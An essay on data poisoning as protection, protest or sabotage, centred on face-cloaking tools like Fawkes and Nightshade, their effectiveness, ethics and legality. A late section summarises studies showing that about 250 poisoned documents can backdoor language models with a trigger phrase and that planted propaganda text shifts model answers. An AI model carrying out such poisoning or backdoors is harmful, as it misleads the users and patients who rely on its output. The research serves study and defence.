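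Shen and colleagues published TensorClog as a method. It never became a program for the public, and no public code for it seems to exist. Fowl and colleagues wrote their own version for the 2021 retest, and another competent programmer could do the same. But the method depends on details of the tracker's training, such as the starting values of the new layer, which programming skill can't reveal. Many face-protection tools are also hard to obtain. Wenger and colleagues counted more than a dozen proposed in the 12 months before their survey, most of which remained research prototypes.

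### Downloads and willingness to post

People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, the latest figure the developers have published. Downloads averaged roughly 50,000 a month between August 2020 and April 2021, and about half that over the following year. The total presumably includes repeat downloads after updates, as well as downloads by researchers and perhaps some trackers. It doesn't measure how many cloaked photos people posted. Lagogiannis and colleagues write that few people regularly use such tools, partly because of how the altered pictures look.

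In an earlier study from the same group, *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people in the United States for about an hour each. The participants applied Fawkes, LowKey, a face pixelator and emoji stickers to their own photos. When they couldn't clearly see what Fawkes or LowKey had changed, they doubted that it protected them. When they could see the changes, they often disliked them and found the faces slightly inhuman. Making the changes fainter therefore improves how the photos look but gives users more reason to doubt that they are protected.

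Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. The much larger AuraMask study used pictures of strangers, partly because the researchers expected the wait for Fawkes and LowKey to put people off. In a second task, participants chose up to three of 14 alterations they would feel comfortable using on their own photos. They preferred most of the AuraMask filters to Fawkes and LowKey. The researchers designed the AuraMask filters themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

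A user study in *Face-Off* (2020), which presents another tool for altering faces, was more encouraging. Participants uploaded a picture they chose and received a version altered at a random strength. Nearly all the privacy-conscious participants agreed to post the result on social media, however strong the change. The others were likely to refuse the stronger versions. Participants only stated what they would do, but the difference between the groups matters to Alice. She needs her less concerned friends to accept the altered pictures too, because one unaltered photo posted by a friend can undo her cloaks.

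### Checking whether a cloak works

Alice can see what a cloak does to her photo, but not where a tracker's extractor places it in feature space. Researchers call a model a black box when the person trying to mislead it knows nothing about its workings. Ramirez and colleagues note that this person may still be able to send the model queries and study its outputs. Alice usually can't send queries, since Clearview sells its searches to police forces and government agencies.

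A Fawkes user gets no warning when a cloak fails. The face search happens on someone else's computer, and the person in the photo may never hear about it.

The instructions for Fawkes include the question "How do I know my images are secure?" In the copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the developers answer that they are working on it and that test scripts "will be ready shortly". Another copy on GitHub gives two ways to test the protection, both requiring some coding experience.

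For everyone else, BGR suggests uploading the original and the cloaked photo to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because the two pictures have the same pose, clothes and background, so the chatbot could correctly answer "yes" without recognising the face. Alice would learn very little about Clearview from a "no", since Clearview may use a completely different model.

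A better test is to run a public extractor on the cloaked photos and a new, unaltered picture, then measure the distance between their features. This can show that a cloak fails, but not that it works against other extractors. When Lagogiannis and colleagues compared different photos of the same person, one of them cloaked with Fawkes at its high setting, Facenet matched only 9 per cent of the pairs. ArcFace matched 56.5 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent when neither photo was cloaked, so a user who had tested only on Facenet would have greatly overestimated the protection.

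Alice could also look for herself on a public face search engine. But if it found nothing, she wouldn't know whether her cloaks had worked or the company running it had never copied her photos. She would also have to give the company an unaltered picture of her face to run the search.

### False confidence

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned that people who trust a cloak may post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. No experiment seems to have tested this with cloaking tools, but there is evidence from other kinds of privacy protection. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether people disclose more when they feel in control of their information. Participants with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2012). Brandimarte and colleagues conclude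 that a technology meant to protect people can leave them more exposed if they respond by sharing enough extra information.

Whether a cloak helps depends on how many more photos people post because of it. Suppose a tracker can still match half of all cloaked photos. A user who posts 30 cloaked photos instead of 20 ordinary ones gives the tracker 15 usable photos rather than 20, but posting 60 cloaked photos gives it 30. If the tracker later adopts a model that can match cloaked photos reliably, every extra photo leaves the user more exposed. The most careful people have the most to lose from trusting a cloak, because a lookup may need only one match, and someone who would have posted nothing can be worse off after a single cloaked photo.

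The interviews by Logas and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their participants doubted the protection, and people who doubt it have little reason to post more. But the researchers recruited these participants for a study, and people who seek out Fawkes themselves may trust it more, especially if they have read the project page's claim that it was "100% effective". BGR still quoted that claim in 2026, although it added that the tool's effectiveness against newer systems was unclear.

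Cherepanova and colleagues were more cautious about LowKey. They wrote that it doesn't always protect users and that they hoped people would remain careful about what they revealed in public. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that a false sense of security is a valid concern, but reply that people with far fewer resources than the trackers can't reasonably expect guarantees, and that the tools are justified if users receive "adequate risk communication".

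That condition is sensible but hard to meet. Nobody outside Clearview can tell Alice how likely its current system is to recognise her from cloaked photos. An honest warning could list the extractors the developers had tested the tool on, with the dates and results, but most users wouldn't know how to apply that to their own situation.

### Public access and maintenance

Anyone can download Fawkes, including trackers. In 2020, Clearview's chief executive suggested that the company could use it to teach its own model to read altered images. According to UChicago News, Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team replied that training on cloaked images would corrupt the model, because Clearview wouldn't know which photos were cloaked. That may be true of photos the company scrapes, but trackers who run Fawkes on their own collections know which photos are cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had this information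 when they trained their adapted extractor.

The developers could restrict the program to people they trust, but then most people who need it couldn't get it. Outside researchers would also find it harder to test. Much of what is known about Fawkes's weaknesses comes from people who downloaded it.

Developers can respond to a new recognition model by updating their tool. For version 1.0 of Fawkes, they replaced the surrogate extractor with newer ArcFace models and moved the code to a new version of its machine-learning library, according to Softpedia. Such updates require people who understand face recognition and have time to test the results. Few people did this work for Fawkes. In 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed 115 sets of code changes by four people, and its measure of how evenly they shared the work implies that one of them made about 110.

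BGR dates the program's last update to May 2022. The Ecosyste.ms record from March 2025 shows a last revision to the public code on 2 August 2023, and 42 open problem reports and requests. People could still download the program in early 2026, but nobody seems to be actively maintaining it. A new user gets cloaks computed on extractors chosen in 2021 and can't use the program to check whether those cloaks are out of date.

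### Who is able to poison data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the public can use its data to put pressure on technology companies. People can poison their data, withhold or delete it (a "data strike"), or give it to a competitor. Vincent and colleagues judge that poisoning has the highest barriers to entry. It takes time, effort and internet bandwidth, and may require machine-learning knowledge and coordination with others.

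Giving data to a competitor is the easiest, because people can keep using the original service. A data strike falls in between. For Alice, it would mean deleting her old photos and posting no new ones. She wouldn't need any special software, but she might find it hard to give up sharing pictures with her friends.

Vincent and colleagues conclude that poisoning favours machine-learning researchers, technologists and others with strong technical skills, who are already relatively privileged. They add that these people could use their position to help others. Fawkes's developers did this by taking on the difficult work of choosing an extractor and writing the search, then giving the program away.

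The ranking is a judgement based on earlier research, and the barriers vary a lot between kinds of poisoning. Vincent and colleagues also count leaving disliked music playing to mislead a recommendation system, which takes no skill. Fawkes is nearly as easy to run. Technical skill matters more in judging the result. A programmer can test a cloak on several extractors and notice that the software is old, while other users have to rely on the developers' claims or a news article.

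### Cloaking by the platform

The Fawkes team hoped that photo-sharing sites and social networks would offer cloaking as an option, UChicago News reported. This would remove most of the work for users and let them use cloaking on phones. A site could also cloak the pictures that a user's friends post of them. Vincent and colleagues imagine a separate website that prepares poisoned data for its users, including images with small pixel changes.

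A large site would need a fast method to cloak its users' photos. Suppose, for illustration, that people upload 100 million photos a day. At 60 seconds each, cloaking them would take about 69,000 processors running around the clock. At two seconds each, which is within the range for AuraMask, it would take about 2,300. The site would also receive the original photos, so its users would have to trust it not to build a face recognition model of its own.

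In return, the site could compute the cloaks on a private extractor that never leaves its servers. But a tracker could open an account, upload clean photos and save the cloaked versions, collecting pairs to train on. The adapted extractor of 2021 needed at most 16,000 training photos. If the site allowed 50 uploads a day, a tracker with 20 accounts could collect that many pairs in 16 days.

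## Protection, protest or sabotage

People alter training data for very different reasons. Alice changes her holiday photos so that strangers can't identify her. A group of customers might alter theirs to make a company drop a policy, and a troll might do it to ruin a service that other people need. The calculation can be the same each time, so a definition has to look at the aim, the target and who bears the harm:

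| | Aim | Target | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Keep others from using one's own data against one's wishes | A system that takes the data without permission | Mainly the tracker |
| Protest | Make an organisation change what it does | That organisation's systems | The organisation and, to some extent, its customers |
| Sabotage | Make a system fail | A system that other people rely on | The people who rely on it |

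Some writers use "sabotage" more broadly. *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an article in Stuff by three researchers at Monash University, describes data poisoning as a modern form of the sabotage that workers have long used in labour disputes, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls. By the table's definitions, the hotel staff's action is a protest, but it also harms the guests. The greater the share of the harm that falls on bystanders like these, the closer a protest comes to sabotage.

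Vincent and colleagues argue that whether people see poisoning as political dissent or sabotage depends on the society and the details of the case. For example, the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* urges people to consider poisoning pictures that criminals might turn into deepfakes, and describes a prototype tool for this called Silverer. A police commander compares the method to speed bumps on an illegal drag racing strip.

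### Four cases

Alice's cloaks are the clearest example of protection. She alters only pictures of herself, and the tracker's system still recognises everyone else. She demands nothing from the tracker and would prefer that it never noticed the cloaks.

A coordinated campaign against a company is a protest if its participants want something the company could grant. Vincent and colleagues imagine a group that poisons part of its data and offers the "antidote" in return for a concession. But they point out that poisoning generally hurts a company by making its service worse for other users. If thousands of people play songs they dislike, other listeners get bad recommendations. That seems tolerable in a serious dispute, but vandalising Wikipedia to hurt the companies that train on it does not. Vincent and colleagues expect poisoning such shared sources to do much more harm than good, because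 it also affects readers and organisations outside the dispute.

A suspect who cloaks photos to avoid the police wants the same thing as Alice, but the cloaking may harm the victims of a crime. The table doesn't settle this case. The argument for protection is that the tracker has no right to the data. That argument is much weaker when police search lawfully for someone they have good reason to suspect than when an officer wants to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration, but a cloak can't block one kind of search and allow the other.

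In the Fawkes paper, Shan and colleagues accept that, like most privacy tools, Fawkes can serve "malicious bad actors", such as criminals hiding from agencies that rely on services like Clearview. They expect it to have the most effect on unauthorised models built from public images, and less on agencies with legal access to face images. They leave a closer study of the conflict between privacy and authorised use to later work.

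In practice, Fawkes would not help most suspects much, because the weaknesses that make it unreliable for Alice make it equally unreliable for them.

Corrupting data for a medical system is sabotage, because patients bear the harm. Schoettner's seminar slides, *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026), describe poisoned data changing the order in which patients receive surgery or organ transplants. They also mention a possible gentler motive, such as keeping one's own medical data from large technology companies. A patient who falsifies a record for that reason has a protective aim, but the harm should count for more than the motive, because other patients could suffer if the record helps train a model that recommends treatment.

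The same applies to a system that blocks hate speech. Someone who trains it to let abuse through might see this as a protest against censorship, but it harms the people who then receive the abuse.

### Arguments for and against

Vincent and colleagues connect poisoning with two older ideas. Obfuscation, a term they take from Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, means hiding real information among false or useless information. The browser extension AdNauseam, for example, clicks on every ad it finds, so the clicks reveal nothing about the person's interests. Protective optimisation technologies, which Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed, let people affected by an automated system counter its results from outside. Residents might, for instance, send false traffic reports to a navigation app to keep it from directing cars down their street.

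Both ideas start from an imbalance of power. People who post pictures can't see or control what a company does with them. Schoettner's slides add two arguments from work by Adomaitis and Oak: a right to privacy includes the right to change one's mind about it, and attacks meant to protect privacy are often a response to earlier misuse. The first argument fits Alice, who may have been happy to share her photos before anyone could use them to identify her in the street.

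Stuff argues that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience when AI companies, with state approval, damage people's rights. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, who saw civil disobedience as a stabilising device in a constitutional system. But Rawls meant public acts intended to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Fawkes is supposed to go unnoticed, so using it makes no such appeal. Self-defence, which doesn't have to be public, is a better justification.

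The first objection to poisoning is that it is deceptive, which Vincent and colleagues call inherent in the method. How much this matters depends on who is deceived. Alice's friends see a slightly altered photo that is still clearly of her, and she never promised a scraper accurate data. But someone who lies on a dating site to confuse its algorithm also misleads the people looking for a partner there.

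The main problem with the navigation example is also its effect on other people. When residents report a false traffic jam, the cars go down another street, perhaps one whose residents don't know how to do the same.

Stuff raises the further problem that people trust AI systems too much. A protester may hope that a damaged model will drive customers away, but customers may keep using it and believe its mistakes. The damage could then continue for a long time without putting pressure on the company.

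Hate groups can use these methods too. Vincent and colleagues report that such groups already fill "data voids", search terms for which little other material exists, with hateful content. In 2016, internet trolls taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist comments, and the company withdrew it within 24 hours. Vincent and colleagues suggest designing tools to make harmful uses harder, for instance by limiting each tool to altering the kinds of image that matter to a particular company. Fawkes is already fairly narrow because it alters only faces. A general tool for poisoning text would be much easier to misuse.

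### When someone else gets the match

Fawkes may also harm someone who has nothing to do with the dispute. In the earlier example, the system identified a street camera's photo of Alice as Ben, which is the kind of result Shan and colleagues intended. If the camera was recording a theft, the police might visit Ben.

Whether this happens depends first on the system's distance limit. Ben's stored photos are at a distance of 1.88 from the camera picture. If the limit is 1, the system returns no match and Ben is safe. If the limit is 2, it identifies the person in the picture as Ben, as does a classifier that must always return a name. Shan and colleagues note that Amazon's service only returns a match above a similarity threshold.

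A larger database helps Alice avoid identification, but it also makes a convincing false match more likely. Among a few hundred people, the nearest stranger may look quite unlike her. Among a hundred million, somebody probably looks a lot like her, and that person's photos may fall within even a strict limit.

What happens to Ben then depends on how the operator uses the match. An investigator who treats it as a lead and checks where Ben was that day will probably clear him, but one who treats it as proof may not.

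Still, the cloak doesn't make Ben look any more like Alice. Without it, her photos would be at the top of the results, and Ben would come second. A working cloak removes the correct match from the results, as if Alice had never posted a photo. Nobody would say people have a duty to put their faces online to protect others from false matches. So Alice seems no more to blame than someone who stays offline, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever runs the system and acts on its results.

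This defence doesn't cover Sybil accounts, for which the program deliberately moves pictures of another person towards Alice's real features. The picture labelled "Sam" in the earlier example was only 0.14 from the camera picture, close enough for a strict system to accept. If Alice takes the pictures from a public source rather than from a friend, the person in them has no chance to agree to the risk. Generated faces are the safest choice, although they might resemble a real person by chance.

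A cloak with a target can also put Alice at risk. Her cloaked photos lie near (6, 5), close to Erik, the target the program chose for her, at (7, 6). If Erik isn't in the database and a camera photographs him, the nearest stored photos are Alice's, at a distance of about 1.41. A system that accepts matches within a distance of 2 would identify him as Alice, and she could be blamed for something he did. The later version of Fawkes has no target by default, but it still moves her photos to a part of feature space where other people's faces may lie.

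Shan and colleagues report misidentifications only from their own experiments and describe no real case in which a cloak led the police to the wrong person. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because neither the police nor Ben would know that Alice had cloaked her photos. False matches have led to wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a system matched a shop's camera footage to his driving licence photo, though nothing suggests that cloaking was involved.

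### How much damage a small amount of data can do

Availability methods such as TensorClog do serious damage only if they alter most of the training data, because a modest share of clean data restores most of the model's accuracy. Fowl and colleagues note that early methods could work by altering a small share of the data, but mostly against simple models.

Vincent and colleagues cite two studies that needed much less, one under 1 per cent of the training set and the other 3 per cent, and conclude that such amounts can meaningfully change a classifier's performance. The first study, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, only made a network misclassify a picture chosen in advance, and did not try to lower its overall accuracy. Such an error could matter a great deal if the picture shows a tumour, but it wouldn't give a group of protesters much bargaining power.

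Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. The model would produce gibberish when the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size.

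The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, large models may be easier targets, because they are trained on more text from sources that nobody checks.

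Stuff overstates the result when it writes that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models "of any size". Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and the gibberish appeared only after the trigger. In a separate test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A backdoor that ordinary customers never set off is of little use in a protest, but it suits a saboteur who wants to remain unnoticed.

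*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studied poisoning without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) placed biased text in public discussions of the kind that language models learn from, and measured how often the model then preferred the favoured answer. For a small model with 65 million parameters, the results were:

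| Poisoned share of the text | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer questions, removed more than half of the shift at the highest share. Larger models kept less than 15 per cent of it, compared with about 40 per cent for the small one. The remaining shift needs no trigger and could affect anyone who asks about the subject, so a propaganda group would find it more useful than making a model produce gibberish.

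*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures general damage to a language model by how much worse the model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grows. It finds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen its effect when a trained model learns from it, though the experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls.

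These findings don't show that Fawkes or TensorClog is any stronger, because they concern text and a poisoner who could write whole documents. Alice can only make small changes to her own pictures.

Poisoning even a tiny share of a model's training data could be dangerous in medicine, where a patient who gets a wrong answer about a drug has no way of knowing that someone planted it. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2025 study in Nature Medicine that tested the effect of replacing 0.001 per cent of a language model's training text with medical misinformation.

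### Nightshade

Nightshade, from the University of Chicago group that made Fawkes, is a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It falls between protest and sabotage. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool as a way to make training on unlicensed pictures risky. Fawkes affects only what a system learns about the person using it, but Nightshade tries to change what an image generator produces for all its users.

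Nightshade exploits the fact that even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Among 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appeared with about 0.1 per cent, and more than 92 per cent of the nouns tested each appeared with less than 0.04 per cent. To damage what a model has learned about dogs, the altered pictures only have to compete with the other dog pictures, not with the whole collection. Like Fawkes, Nightshade moves each picture in feature space while keeping its appearance, so a picture that looks like a dog might have the features of a cat.

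With 100 altered pictures, the attack on one concept succeeded 85 per cent of the time on SDXL, a leading open image generator in 2023. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each made the whole model worse. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, not far from the 49.4 of a model that produces random noise.

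That took 25,000 pictures, far fewer than the "millions" that Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* says are needed to disrupt a large model. The number for a commercial generator is uncertain. The SDXL tests simulated a company updating an existing model with new pictures, and altered pictures make up a larger share of such an update than they would of a full collection. Ben Zhao, who worked on both tools, admitted that people might misuse the method but said an attacker would need thousands of samples to do real damage to larger models, according to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*.

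The argument for Nightshade is that artists have few other options. They can use a file on their website to ask automated collectors to stay away, but companies can ignore the request, and artists can't reliably check whether they do. Shan, Ding and colleagues hoped that the risk of a damaged model would make companies respect these requests or pay for licences. They also argued that Nightshade would work even if companies learned to detect it, because the companies would then leave the altered pictures out of training, which is what the artists wanted.

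*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) undermines that argument. It presents a tool that detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. The researchers trained their detector on examples made with the public tools, much as others had done with Fawkes. But LightShed also removes the alteration, so a company can restore the picture and train on it. Still, a company that does this can't claim that it didn't know the artist objected.

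People had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Foerster and colleagues said they published their method, LightShed, to warn artists and encourage better tools. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says existing tools offer only a false sense of protection.

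Nightshade may still be useful as a protest. Brown Political Review argues that it unites artists against a common opponent even if it fails technically. The harm to others is also small compared with the medical case. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake immediately and use a different generator. Nightshade is therefore easier to defend than most attacks on a system with many users, but it would be harder to defend if people began to depend on the same model for something more important than pictures.

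### What platforms stand to gain

A social media company that altered its users' uploads to hold back competitors could also present this as protecting users' privacy, and Fowl and colleagues mention both aims. But the company could keep training its own models on the originals, so its interests and Alice's would coincide only as long as she wasn't worried about the company itself tracking her.

Everyone else who uses public pictures would lose something too. A university group studying bias in image models, or a small firm building a tool that describes pictures to blind people, would get the same spoiled data as Clearview. And if the platform returned only altered copies when users asked for their photos, those users couldn't take useful data to a competitor. Vincent and colleagues consider moving data to a competitor the easiest way for the public to put pressure on a large company.

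This use doesn't fit any row of the table well. It protects data, but the company decides what counts as unwanted use, and part of the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. It would be much easier to defend if the company asked users for permission and gave researchers access to clean copies.

Companies can also poison data more directly. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks in which fake users submit ratings to make a shop's recommendation system promote a chosen product. These attacks are meant to make a profit, and they harm the shop's customers.

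### Legality

In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines how two of the Act's provisions might apply to poisoning. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. The other forbids knowingly sending information, code or commands and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation.

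Courts disagreed about the first provision at the time. Some read it broadly, so that breaking a website's terms of service could make someone liable, and poisoning might count. Others required a person to get past a technical barrier, which poisoning doesn't involve. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in June 2021 it did. This makes the access provision much less of a threat to people who poison data.

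The damage provision is more serious. The Act defines damage broadly enough to include anything that makes data or a computer system less reliable or available. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning very likely meets this definition and would violate the provision unless the defendant had a good defence. A political motive may not be enough. They cite a 2011 case in which a building company sued a labour union over a flood of emails that disrupted its business, and the appeals court allowed the claim under this provision to proceed.

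But they assumed a customer who deliberately feeds bad data to a service that learns from its users. Alice posts her photos on a social network that allows it, and the tracker copies them without asking her. A prosecutor would have to argue that she caused the transmission to the tracker's computer and intended to damage that computer. She could reply that she only changed her own pictures and that the tracker chose to take them. Her argument seems strong, but it would be safer to rely on if a court had accepted it.

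An artist who uses Nightshade is in a weaker position, because the tool's stated purpose is to damage models that train on the pictures. The artist could still argue that a company would suffer no damage if it respected the request not to use the pictures. Someone who corrupts a hospital's data has neither defence, and the Act treats harm to a person's medical diagnosis or treatment as an aggravating factor.

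There are also legal risks beyond criminal law. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention claims under state law for breach of contract or for interfering with someone's business. Stuff says that poisoning an AI model would probably break the company's terms of service, and that British computer misuse law might also apply.

The EU's AI Act mostly addresses data poisoning through duties on the companies that build AI systems. Article 15 requires them to take measures against it, where appropriate, in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This duty doesn't settle whether someone like Alice may alter her own photos. It could still affect her indirectly, because a company that filters out poisoned data to comply may also learn to detect cloaks.

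In April 2026, Stuff still described the legal status of data poisoning by individual users as unclear, and Schoettner noted in May that there was "not much information" on its legality. States that poison data also face few clear rules. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* argues that the law of armed conflict rarely covers poisoning carried out before a war begins, even if the harm appears during it.

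This uncertainty probably discourages law-abiding people more than malicious ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about terms of service, which seldom stop determined attackers but can scare off researchers who read them and want to obey the law. A troll using a false name has much less to fear from a lawsuit than an artist with a reputation to protect, who may decide that Nightshade isn't worth the risk.
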